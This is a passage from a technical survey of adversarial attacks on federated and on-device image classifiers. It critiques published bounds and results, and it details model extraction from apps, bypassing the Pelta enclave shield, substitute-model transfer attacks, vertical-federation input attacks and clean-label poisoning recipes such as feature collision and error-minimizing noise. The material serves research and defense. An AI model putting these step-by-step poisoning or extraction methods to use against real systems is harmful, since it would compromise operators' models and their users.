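1. Assume that the loss changes by at most $\iota$ per unit of change in the weights. The gap is then at most $\iota \|w_A - w_V\|$.
2. Both clients start the round from the same global weights, so the distance between their weights is initially zero.
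3. Each takes $m$ local steps of size $\eta$. At every step, the different class mixes add at most $\eta G D$ to the distance, where $G$ is the largest gradient and $D$ measures the difference between the class mixes. The existing distance also grows by a factor of at most $b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\gamma$, where $\gamma$ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the weights.
4. Adding up all the steps gives

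$$\big|\ell(x', y; w_A) - \ell(x', y; w_V)\big| \le \iota\, \eta\, G\, D \sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}, \qquad D = \sum_c |p_A(c) - p_V(c)|,$$

where $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of class $c$ in each client's data. For simplicity, this version uses a single $G$ for all steps, while the original allows a different value at each step.

### Problems with the theorem

The formula above corrects two errors in the published theorem. The published version sums the differences $p_V(c) - p_A(c)$ without absolute values. Each client's class shares add up to 1, so that sum is always zero. For example, if the attacker has 80% cats and 20% dogs and the victim has 30% and 70%, the differences are −0.5 and 0.5, which cancel. With absolute values, $D = 1$. Absolute values are needed because each class has its own gradient, so a surplus of dogs doesn't cancel a shortage of cats. The published proof uses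 one symbol for the gradients of all classes, which hides this distinction.

The theorem and the last line of its proof also add the class difference to the sum over local steps. But the previous step in the proof, which bounds the distance between the two clients' weights, multiplies them. If they were added, the class difference would be zero and the rest of the bound would not depend on how the two clients' data differ. The theorem as printed therefore doesn't support the paper's claim that transfer depends on how the data differ, but the corrected version, which multiplies them, does.

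Even after these corrections, the bound becomes zero when two clients have the same class mix, which would mean that local training leaves them with identical weights. That requires each class to have the same average gradient on both clients. The average gradients differ if one client's parked cars have snow on them and the other's don't, and usually even if the clients have different photographs of similar cars.

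Assuming a shared starting point excludes some attackers that the threat model allows. A former client starts from an older global model, and so does a client that the server didn't select for the latest round. For these attackers, the bound needs another term, $\iota\, b^m \|w_A^0 - w_V^0\|$, for the distance between the two starting points. If $b$ is greater than 1, this term grows with every local step.

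The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. Suppose $\eta = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and each client takes 100 local steps. Then $b = 1.099$, and the proof limits the distance between the weights to about $1{,}270\, G D$. But 100 steps of size 0.01 move each client's weights by at most $G$, so the distance can't exceed $2G$ whatever data they have. The theorem improves on that limit only if the class mixes are almost identical, with $D$ below about 0.0016.

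The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, so it can show that an attack must transfer between similar clients, but not that the attack will fail between different ones. An operator therefore can't use it to argue that differences between clients' data protect them from transferred attacks.

### Correlations and success rates

The experiments support a link better than the theorem does. Xiong and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, VGG11 and WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 10 or 100 clients. Attacks succeeded much less often when the attacker's and victim's weights were further apart. The loss gap also tended to grow with the difference in class mix. The researchers measured that difference with absolute values, as the corrected theorem requires. The rank correlations were above 0.4 and 0.5 on the two datasets. The squares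 of 0.4 and 0.5 are 0.16 and 0.25, so most of the variation in the ranking of the gaps is unrelated to the ranking of the class differences.

Xiong and colleagues report p-values of about zero, but these probably overstate the evidence. A hundred clients form 4,950 pairs, and each client appears in 99 of them, so the pairs aren't independent observations.

The correlation also did little to protect undefended clients. Xiong and colleagues ran four attacks with 100 steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, three of them designed to improve transfer. With non-IID data, the models classified between 75.56% and 95.34% of unaltered images correctly, depending on the dataset and network. Every attack reduced accuracy to below 1%, as it did with IID data. They say that attacks on undefended models tend to work slightly less well with non-IID data, but they report the accuracies under attack only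 as "< 1", which is too coarse to show such a difference. They used three degrees of skew in the class mixes and don't say which one produced these figures.

Accuracy below 1% is hard to reconcile with the finding that attack success drops sharply as the models move apart. Perhaps few clients in these tests had models that were far apart. FedProx returns participating clients to the same global weights every round, and they made only three passes over their own data before the next average.

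This may also be why Xiong and colleagues' attacks did more damage than those on Kim and colleagues' personalized models, which kept 13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. FedEM gives each client its own lasting mixture, whereas FedProx repeatedly pulls the clients' weights back together. But Xiong and colleagues also used ten times as many steps and attacks better suited to transfer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from personalization.

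## Federated attackers who cannot read the full model

A FedAvg client is a white-box attacker only if it can read the weights that the server sends. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) argues that deployed systems usually prevent this. It gives the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning to predict the next word. Users install an app that handles the training and encrypts its messages to the server. The model is on the user's phone, but the user would have to break into the app or decrypt its traffic to read it.

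### How well apps hide their models

Studies of ordinary phone apps suggest that hiding a model is difficult. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models without encryption. When an app encrypted its model, the researchers ran the app on their own device and copied the model from memory after the app had decrypted it. They report that these deliberately simple methods worked for 66% of the apps that encrypted their models.

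Extracting one model can expose many apps, because developers often buy the same model from a supplier. Sun and colleagues extracted 18 distinct models, affecting 347 apps, which they put at 43% of all apps with protected models. The 66% presumably refers only to the apps they ran.

An attacker can extract a model from an app and then craft adversarial examples against it. *Smart App Attack* (2022) describes unpacking an app with a standard tool, searching it for model files, and identifying the public model that the developers adapted. The attacker then uses that public model to help build the attack. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on models that run on users' devices. About a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but the review found no paper on defending against them. It excluded work on on-device training,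 where federated defenses would appear.

The objection therefore holds for casual participants but not for determined ones.

### Shielding part of the model in hardware

Encryption stops protecting a model once the app decrypts it for use. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, avoids this by running code in a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the device can't read. But phone enclaves are small, some with at most 30 MB of memory, while large vision transformers often exceed 500 MB.

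Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023), in *Pelta*, proposed hiding only the first layers. Let $h$ be the output of those layers. The gradient an attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top \nabla_h \ell,$$

where $J$ lists how much each value in $h$ changes with each input value. The attacker can compute $\nabla_h \ell$ from the visible layers, but Pelta keeps $J$ and the weights that determine it in the enclave.

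For example, suppose the hidden layer computes $h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2$ and $h_2 = 3x_1 - x_2$, and the attacker finds that $\nabla_h \ell = (1, -1)$. The input gradient is $(1 - 3,\ 2 + 1) = (-2, 3)$, so the attacker should lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$. Without the four hidden weights, the attacker can't determine the sign of either component of the input gradient.

A fuller paper, Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber (2023), *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*, tested the defense on 1,000 images that each model classified correctly before the attack. These are the shares still classified correctly on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of about 8/255:

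| Model | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | APGD, no shield | APGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |

The two ViT transformers kept most of their accuracy, but APGD, which sets its own step size, still fooled the shielded convolutional networks on more than 40% of images. In a system that picks ViT-L/16 or BiT at random for each image, shielding both models raised robust accuracy from 27.2% to 98.8%. When only the ViT was shielded, BiT's accuracy fell to 0.3% because the attack concentrated on the model that was still visible.

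The amount of memory needed is uncertain. The estimate for the pair is less than 16 MB in the fuller paper and 28.96 MB in the first. For BiT alone, the estimates are 65 KB and 16.95 MB. Queyrut and colleagues expect each call to the enclave to take between microseconds and a few milliseconds, but they simulated the enclave and didn't measure its effect on speed.

The robustness figures were measured against a weak attacker, who replaced the missing $J^\top$ with a random operation. A better attacker could try to reconstruct the hidden layers. Their output $h$ has to leave the enclave because the visible layers need it. In the example above, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give $h = (1, 3)$ and $h = (2, -1)$, which reveals all four weights.

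The shielded part of a ViT is nearly as simple. It cuts the image into patches, multiplies each patch by one fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset for the patch's position. A color patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, so the matrix has 768 rows, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches. An attacker who can read $h$ could recover the offsets and the matrix in five runs, using one blank image for the offsets and four more images that each reveal up to 196 rows of the matrix.

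The attacker may not need to do this, because many models start from public weights, and the first layers of the public version may be close enough. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that defenders train their own first layers. They also say that Pelta gives no protection against black-box attacks. Pelta is a form of gradient masking, and it only slows an attack down because an attacker who has the phone can run the shielded model as often as they like.

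### Honest clients who keep their data

An app can hide the weights from its users, but it can't hide their own data from them. The attack that Li and colleagues propose uses only that data:

1. A group of clients joins the federation and trains honestly.
2. After training, they pool their data and train a substitute model.
3. They compute adversarial examples on the substitute and use them against the federated model.

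As with Kim and colleagues' spammer, there are no malicious updates to detect.

The main experiment divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images randomly among 100 clients, 500 each. The target model was a ResNet50, and ten clients took part in each training round. Training stopped when the model reached 90% accuracy. The attack was PGD with 10 steps, no restarts and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

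They measured success by the transfer rate. Let $S$ be the set of test images that both models classify correctly and whose adversarial versions fool the substitute. The transfer rate is

$$\frac{\text{number of images in } S \text{ whose adversarial versions also fool the target}}{\text{number of images in } S}.$$

If both models correctly classify the same 600 of 1,000 test images, and the attack fools the substitute on 500 of those and the target on 400 of the 500, the transfer rate is 80%. The rate excludes images that the substitute misclassifies without an attack, so it isn't the share of the target's predictions that an attacker can change. This exclusion matters most when the substitute was trained on very little data, because it then misclassifies many images.

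### How many clients the attack needs

The plain substitute learned only from the pooled data. The improved one started from weights trained on ImageNet and used data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. These are the transfer rates with PGD:

| Malicious clients | Their images | Plain substitute | Improved substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.49% | 36% |
| 2 | 1,000 | About 3% | 48% |
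| 5 | 2,500 | – | 70% |
| 7 | 3,500 | – | 80% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 57.69% | Above 80% |
| 20 | 10,000 | 90% | – |
| 30 | 15,000 | 83.91% | – |
| 100 | 50,000 | 68.94% | – |

According to the paper's abstract, 3% of the clients' data is enough for "the highest attack rate of over 80%". This matches a result for AutoAttack with three clients, but not for PGD. In the introduction, however, AutoAttack reaches 81% with 5% of clients and 85% with 7%, while in the results section it reaches 85% with 10%. So the rate in the abstract isn't the highest in the paper, and the paper is inconsistent about whether exceeding 80% takes three clients or five. Exceeding 80% also appears to depend on the improved substitute, which uses far more than the clients' own images. A group with only 3% of the data, a plain substitute and PGD would probably do much worse.

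Smaller federations are more exposed because each client has a larger share of the data. With 10 clients, one attacker achieved a transfer rate above 60% and two achieved 90%. With 30 clients, three attackers achieved more than 70% and five achieved 90%. Attackers with the same share of the data in the 100-client test achieved similar rates. A consortium of ten hospitals would therefore have reason to worry about a single dishonest member.

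The results are harder to apply to a phone app. Three percent of 100 million users is three million people, which no attacker is likely to control. But if the number of images matters more than the share, a much smaller group might be enough. The CIFAR-10 tests can't distinguish the effect of number from that of share because they all divide the same 50,000 images.

### Why more data can make the attack worse

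The plain substitute became less effective when it was trained on more than about 20% of the data. Li and colleagues suggest that extra data helps at first because a small dataset produces a poor substitute. Once the substitute is accurate, it differs from the target mainly because it learned from pooled data rather than averaged updates.

They tested this by having the malicious clients train the substitute as a small federation of their own. The transfer rate then kept rising with more data and reached 99%. The attacker doesn't need to know how the real federation divided its data, since a different split made no significant difference.

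Tests between models trained on the full dataset show the same pattern:

| Substitute | Federated target | Centralized target |
|---|---|---|
| Federated | 99.83% | 97.67% |
| Centralized | 71.94% | 91.48% |

No real client would have all the training data, so the 99.83% figure measures how similar two federated models are, not how often a real attack would succeed. But an attacker can choose how to train the substitute model, and imitating federated training works better.

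Li and colleagues also compared their attack with one that queries the target for labels and trains a substitute on those labels. The querying attacker did slightly better than the plain version, but the honest clients did better at every data size when they used federated training. Labeling one client's images takes 500 queries, so ten clients' images take 5,000. The comparison leaves out attacks such as Square Attack, which query the target directly and may need only a few dozen queries for an image. Those attacks need new queries for each image, while a substitute can be reused without further queries.

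A substitute trained on other images from the same distribution worked less well than one trained on the actual training data, and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes, was ineffective. This supports the view that taking part in training gives an attacker an advantage even if the app hides the model. The advantage may be smaller for simpler data, such as the digits in Demontis and colleagues' tests.

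An attacker with an old copy of the model does better than one with a small share of the data. The federated model took about 75 rounds to reach 90% accuracy. Attacks built on copies from rounds 20, 40 and 60 had transfer rates of 89.98%, 91.45% and 94.66%, compared with 57.69% for a plain substitute trained on ten clients' data. The same table lists 91.48% for a white-box attack on the final model, which can't be right, because the main white-box test reduced the model's accuracy to 0.05%. The 91.48% exactly matches the transfer rate between two centralized models, so it may be a copying error.

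### Are federated models more robust?

Li and colleagues conclude that federated models are more robust than centralized ones, especially when both are equally accurate on unaltered images. The white-box results for adversarially trained models give a mixed picture. Each cell shows accuracy without an attack, followed by accuracy under PGD:

| Test | Centralized | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50, stopped early | 81.23% / 23.27% | 80.05% / 36.44% |
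| CIFAR-10, ResNet50, full training | 89.46% / 46.09% | 81.05% / 39.11% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, stopped early | 73.15% / 20.89% | 72.85% / 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, full training | 76.78% / 28.92% | 72.87% / 24.35% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50, stopped early | 50.04% / 31.20% | 50.18% / 38.31% |
| ImageNet200, ResNet50, full training | 55.59% / 32.84% | 54.92% / 41.13% |

On CIFAR-10, the claim holds only when the researchers stop both models at the same clean accuracy. This stops the centralized ResNet50's training early, and its robust accuracy nearly doubles if training continues. An operator would deploy the fully trained version, which is more accurate than the federated model both with and without an attack.

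ImageNet200, a larger set of photographs, provides better evidence for the claim. The fully trained models have almost the same clean accuracy there, and the federated one is 8 points more accurate under attack. However, that test used a budget of only 2/255, and its attack, 10 steps of PGD without restarts, is fairly weak.

The evidence from transfer attacks is also limited. Attacks built on a centralized substitute fooled the federated model less often than the centralized model (71.94% compared with 91.48%), but attacks built on a federated substitute fooled the federated model more often. In further tests with centralized substitutes, transfer rates fell when the federation had more clients or averaged more of them in each round. More varied client data also reduced transfer for the ResNet50, but for the small network, one of the main measures of variation had almost no correlation with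 the transfer rate (0.07). These tests may partly measure how badly a centralized substitute imitates a federated target.

The paper's theorem doesn't settle the question. It concerns the cosine between the two models' gradients, Demontis and colleagues' measure of alignment. For a simplified model and $T$ training steps, the theorem gives a lower limit of the form

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta] \ge k\,(T + \gamma - 1),$$

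where $k$ and $\gamma$ are positive and don't depend on $T$. This can't be true for long training, because the right side grows without limit and a cosine can't exceed 1. The error is in a step that requires the federated model's excess loss to be at least the product of the lengths of the two models' weight vectors. If the models are identical, the excess loss is zero and the product isn't. Li and colleagues also argue that transfer to federated models is lower because their lower limit is lower, which wouldn't follow even from a correct bound.

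### Vertical federated learning

In the systems described so far, each client has different examples with the same features, but in vertical federated learning, each party has different features of the same people. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank and a telecom operator in one city, which keep different records about the same residents.

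Typically, each party runs its own part of the model on its own features and sends the result to a server, which combines the results into a prediction. A dishonest party knows its own features and its part of the model, but not the rest. It takes part in every prediction and can change what it sends.

The two-feature classifier with weights $(2, -1)$ shows how this limits an evasion attack. Suppose party A has the first feature and party B has the second. The input is $(0.3, 0.2)$, which has a score of 0.4. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.15, A can lower the score by 0.30 and B by 0.15. Neither can flip the label alone, but together they can. To succeed alone, A would need a budget above 0.2, and B would need one above 0.4.

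*ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) studies a stronger attack, in which one party sends an "adversarial dominating input" that determines the prediction almost regardless of what the others send. Suppose the bank and the telecom operator each contribute a number to a loan score, and the system approves the loan if the sum is positive. Across customers, the bank's contribution follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the telecom operator sends a record that contributes 1.64, the system approves about 95% of customers. A contribution of 2.33 raises this to 99%.

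An ordinary adversarial example only has to work for one customer, but a dominating input has to work for nearly all of them. If the attacker has a sample of $n$ bank records $b_1, \dots, b_n$, one way to find such an input is to choose the telecom record $a$ that maximizes the average log-probability of the desired result $t$,

$$\max_{a} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t \mid a, b_i).$$

Pang and colleagues developed gradient-based methods for this search. They also used fuzzing, which repeatedly alters the attacker's input, and guided the changes by how strongly the other parties still influenced the prediction. If the system converts the loan score into a probability with the logistic function, a small increase in the bank's contribution raises the probability at a rate of 0.25 per unit when the total score is 0, but only 0.018 per unit when it is 4. The bank could then lose money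 as well as influence, because federations often reward parties according to how much they contribute.

A server can limit this attack by rejecting implausible records. If it rejects any telecom record that contributes more than 1, the attacker can still get about 84% of customers approved, compared with 50% when the telecom contribution is 0. A limit helps more when the other parties' features have more weight in the prediction.

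### Choosing which party to corrupt

An attacker from outside a vertical federation may be able to compromise several parties but not all of them. *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning* (Yao et al., 2024) divides this attack into two problems: finding good perturbations for a given set of corrupted parties, and finding the best set to corrupt. An attacker who can corrupt two of 10 parties has 45 possible pairs to choose from, and one who can corrupt three of 28 has 3,276 possible groups.

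In a linear model, the effects of the parties add up, so the attacker could test each one alone and choose the strongest. This may not work in other models. If two parties have nearly the same information about a customer, changing one may achieve little unless the attacker also changes the other.

Yao and colleagues treat the choice of parties as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each possible set of parties is an "arm", and the reward is the attack's success rate in one round. The attacker has to balance learning about different sets against using the best one found so far.

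Their method first narrows the choice and then uses Thompson sampling, which tries each set about as often as it seems likely to be the best. In an invented example with four parties, an attacker who can corrupt two might have these estimates after several rounds:

| Corrupted pair | Average success | Estimated maximum success |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 45% | 52% |
| A and C | 41% | 50% |
| A and D | 33% | 40% |
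| B and C | 30% | 38% |
| B and D | 22% | 31% |
| C and D | 18% | 27% |

The best average is 45%. Four pairs have an estimated maximum below that, so the attacker sets them aside for now. For each of the other two, the attacker draws a random value from a bell curve around the pair's average, then corrupts the pair with the higher draw. If both curves have a standard deviation of 4 points, the attacker chooses A and B about 76% of the time and A and C about 24%. As the attacker collects more results, the curves become narrower and the attacker chooses the better pair more often.

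This saves many trials, but it assumes the attacker can switch between parties and see how well each attack worked. To compare all the pairs, the attacker must be able to compromise every party at some point. That might be realistic for a network of cheap sensors, but much less so for a group of banks.

### Outsiders who query a federated model

Once a federated model is in use, outsiders can attack it with the same query methods as any other model, since those methods don't depend on how the developers trained it. Deployment affects how many queries they can send. A hosted service can use the defenses against repeated queries described earlier, but if the model runs on the attacker's own phone, the operator may not see the queries. At 50 predictions per second, a HopSkipJump attack with 3,591 queries would take about 72 seconds, though the app may show only a label or a few suggestions.

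Personalized models have some added protection because outsiders can query their own copy, but the adversarial examples they build from it still have to transfer to the victim's. In a vertical federation, every prediction needs data from several parties, so an attacker can't run large numbers of queries without involving those parties.

There is little direct evidence on how federated training affects query attacks. In a master's thesis, *Design and Implementation of a Black-box Robustness Analysis Module*, Li (2024) tested four of these attacks, including Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on Fedstellar. This platform supports decentralized federated learning, in which participants can exchange models without a central server. The attacks' performance depended strongly on the dataset, the number of participants and the method of federation, but hardly on how the participants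 were connected.

An honest client can also combine queries with a substitute model trained on its own data. Li and colleagues expect this to increase the transfer rate but didn't test it. The combination would suit a phone user who can't extract the model, because the app lets them query it and they already have some of the training data.

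## Perturbed examples placed in training data

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the training data before the model is trained, whereas an evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model. The poisoner can therefore influence the model's weights but has to predict how training will affect them. In the attacks below, the images keep their correct labels and most of the changes are small, so a person checking the data may notice nothing wrong.

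People can also use the same methods to stop others from training on their data. For example, a social media company could perturb its users' photographs before publishing them, so that a model trained on scraped copies would fail.

### An optimization with training inside it

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, write the attacker's problem as one optimization inside another:

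$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x, y; w(\delta))\big] \quad \text{where} \quad w(\delta) \in \arg\min_w \sum_i \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; w).$$

The inner problem is ordinary training, in which the victim finds the weights that best fit the perturbed data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the perturbations $\delta_i$ so that those weights do as badly as possible on unaltered inputs.

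An attacker can solve this exactly for a simple model. Suppose a classifier uses one number that averages 0.6 in cat pictures and 0.4 in dog pictures. Training puts the boundary halfway between the two averages and gives each side the label of the class whose average lies there. An attacker who can change the number by at most 0.15 in each picture lowers it by that amount in every cat picture and raises it by that amount in every dog picture, so the averages become 0.45 and 0.55. The boundary stays at 0.5, but the labels of the two sides swap, and the trained classifier classifies an ordinary cat picture as a dog.

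Deep networks have no such formula for the result of training. Sixty passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128 take about 23,000 steps, and the attacker would have to differentiate through all of them to update the perturbations once. Making 250 updates would take almost 6 million training steps. Some researchers have simulated only a few steps of training, but this works poorly on deep networks. Others estimate how much each training image influences the final model, which is unreliable because a deep network's loss is irregular. The more successful attacks replace the full problem with an easier one.

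### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) simplified the problem in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* by targeting one image. The attacker wants the trained model to mislabel this image but can't alter it, for example because it is a photograph taken at a staffed security desk.

Their first experiment attacks a common way of building a classifier, in which the developer takes a public network, freezes every layer except the last, and trains only that one on new data. Let $\phi(x)$ be the output of the frozen layers. To make the model label a particular fish as a dog, the attacker proceeds as follows:

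1. Take the fish picture as the target $t$ and any dog picture as the base $b$.
2. Look for a poison image $p$ that resembles the base but has nearly the same internal features as the target:

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|_2^2.$$

3. To find it, alternate between a gradient step that brings the features closer to the target's and a step that pulls the image back towards the base. The second step takes a weighted average of the two images, for example 80% of the current image and 20% of the base.
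4. Place $p$ where the victim will collect it. A person labels it "dog", which is correct.
5. The victim trains the last layer. To label $p$ as a dog, the decision boundary has to move, and the fish, whose features are almost identical, ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3 with 1,800 clean training images and a single poison. They repeated the attack for each of 1,099 test images, and it succeeded every time. Overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, so the victim would have little reason to suspect an attack. The attack still always succeeded when each pixel value could change by at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

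The conditions favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues say that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible.

A single poison failed when the victim retrained every layer of a small AlexNet, because the earlier layers learned to tell the poison from the target, which removed the collision. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into many different base images before optimizing them. With 50 such poisons and a 30% blend, the attack made the model label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. A 30% blend can change a pixel value by up to 76/255, far more than the usual budget of 8/255. The victim also started from weights that the attacker knew and retrained for only ten passes, which made its training easier to anticipate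 than training from scratch.

### Error-minimizing noise

An ordinary adversarial example raises the model's loss. In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) instead perturb each training image so that the loss is already close to zero, which leaves the model with almost nothing to learn from the image.

This could work because a training example influences the weights less when the classifier already gives its label a high probability. In the two-feature classifier, the gradient of a "positive" example with respect to the weights is proportional to $1 - \sigma(s)$. If a perturbation raises the example's probability from 0.60 to 0.99, this factor drops from 0.40 to 0.01, so the example has about a fortieth of its former influence.

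Both levels of this optimization minimize the same loss:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; w).$$

For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues approximate it in four steps:

1. Train a source model on the perturbed images for ten steps.
2. Adjust each image's perturbation with 20 steps of PGD, moving against the gradient to lower the loss, and clip it to the budget.
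3. Repeat until the source model misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.
4. Discard the source model and publish the images.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images classified 19.93% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.77% after training on the originals.

A second version applies the same perturbation to every image of a class, which reduced accuracy to 16.42%. It probably works mainly by giving the network a shortcut, because the network can learn to recognize the pattern instead of the object, and the pattern is missing at test time. Even random noise that was the same for every image of a class prevented learning later in training, although stopping early avoided most of the damage.

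### Ordinary adversarial examples as poison

Fowl and colleagues use a simpler method. They train a "crafting" model on clean data, fix its weights $w^*$, and maximize its loss on each training image:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; w^*).$$

This is a standard white-box evasion attack, and they ran it with 250 steps of PGD. They then kept each image's original label and trained a new network on the perturbed images. In a second version, the attack moves every image of a class towards the same wrong class. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on clean test images:

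| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Perturbed towards any wrong class, 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Perturbed towards any wrong class, 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class, 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed wrong class, 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

The 6.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is worse than guessing. This can happen because the perturbation adds features of another class while the label stays the same. If dog pictures contain faint cat features and are labeled "dog", the network learns to associate cat features with dogs. It then classifies a clean picture of a cat as a dog.

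Several tests support this explanation. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so merely altering the images isn't enough to cause the drop. The victim model reached 99.99% accuracy on the poisoned training images but only 6.16% on their clean originals. It also confused the pairs of classes that the attack had linked. Replacing the labels with the crafting model's incorrect predictions, as in the relabeling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, raised accuracy on clean test images from 6.25% to 75.69%.

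Huang and colleagues had reported the opposite result, that adversarial perturbations computed separately for each image did not stop a network from learning. They used 20 PGD steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also accounted for random changes to the images during training. These differences may explain part of the conflict, but not all of it, because Fowl and colleagues report that many attacks and settings produced effective poison.

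### What an attacker can know before training

At training time, even a white-box attacker can't know the final weights because they don't exist yet. The attacker could know at most the architecture, the starting weights, the rest of the training data and the training procedure. That would be enough to run the training in advance, though random choices, such as the order of the images, could still change the result. A gray-box attacker knows some of this, and a black-box attacker knows none of it.

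| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker lacks | Data perturbed in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | The frozen layers or the starting weights | The other training data | One image in 1,801, or 50 images |
| Error-minimizing noise | The images to perturb and their labels | The victim's architecture, in some tests | All |
| Adversarial examples as poison | The whole training set and a model trained on clean data | The victim's architecture, starting weights and training procedure | All |

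In the setting Fowl and colleagues call "completely black-box", the model is a black box to the attacker, but the attacker has every training image and can change all of them, which is an unusually strong capability.

Attacks that perturb the whole dataset were only slightly less effective when the attacker guessed the victim's architecture wrong. Error-minimizing noise computed on a ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of three other networks to between 18.89% and 29.00% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial poison computed on a ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of four other networks to between 6.11% and 10.98%.

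Huang and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on one dataset work on another. They computed one perturbation for each class on ImageNet, matched ImageNet classes to CIFAR-10 classes by appearance (golden retrievers to dogs, for example), and applied the perturbations to CIFAR-10. Accuracy still fell to around 10%.

Feature collision depends much more on knowing the model. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable in white-box settings, but notes that different networks extract different features. Suppose the attacker expects the victim's network to compute the feature $2x_1 - x_2$. The target $(0.5, 0.2)$ has the value 0.8 and the base $(0.3, 0.1)$ has 0.5, so changing the base to $(0.4, 0)$ produces a perfect collision. If the network computes $x_1 + 2x_2$ instead, the target has the value 0.9, and the change moves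 the base from 0.5 to 0.4, further from the target. The paper's remedy, which resembles the ensembles used in transfer attacks, is to seek a collision in several networks at once and scale the distances so that no single network dominates.

### When only part of the data is perturbed

The largest drops in accuracy occur only when the attacker perturbs the entire training set. Both teams also mixed perturbed and clean CIFAR-10 images, and compared the result with training on the clean images alone:

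| Share perturbed | Error-minimizing noise: mixed data | Clean part only | Adversarial poison: mixed data | Clean part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| 50% | – | – | 92.20% | 92.48% |
| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% | 88.23% | 87.90% |
| 90% | – | – | 85.34% | 82.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | – | 6.25% | – |

With 90% of the images perturbed, the victim model still reached 85.34% accuracy. In the cat-and-dog example, the attacker must perturb more than two-thirds of the pictures to reverse the averages. But a deep network can recover from a much higher share because it can fit the clean and perturbed images separately.

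Perturbing half of the data harms the victim's model about as much as deleting that half, which is a serious limitation for an attacker trying to ruin the model. The result is better for a data owner, because the perturbed images contribute little to the model.

The owner can do more by perturbing every image of one class or person. Huang and colleagues perturbed all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset with more than 10,000. The trained model recognized those 50 in 16% of clean photographs and everyone else in 86%. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8%. But this doesn't fully hide a person. The model was still good at judging whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from the other people's photographs.

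### Training methods that undo the perturbation

The victim can also choose a training method that the attacker didn't expect. Here are the accuracies of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on fully perturbed data, with a separate perturbation for each image:

| Training method | Error-minimizing noise | Adversarial poison, fixed wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.93% | 7.25% |
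| Cutout (removes part of each image) | 19.30% | 8.11% |
| CutMix (pastes in part of another image) | 22.40% | 10.09% |
| Mixup (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 58.51% | 15.86% |
| Adversarial training | About 85% | 83.01% |

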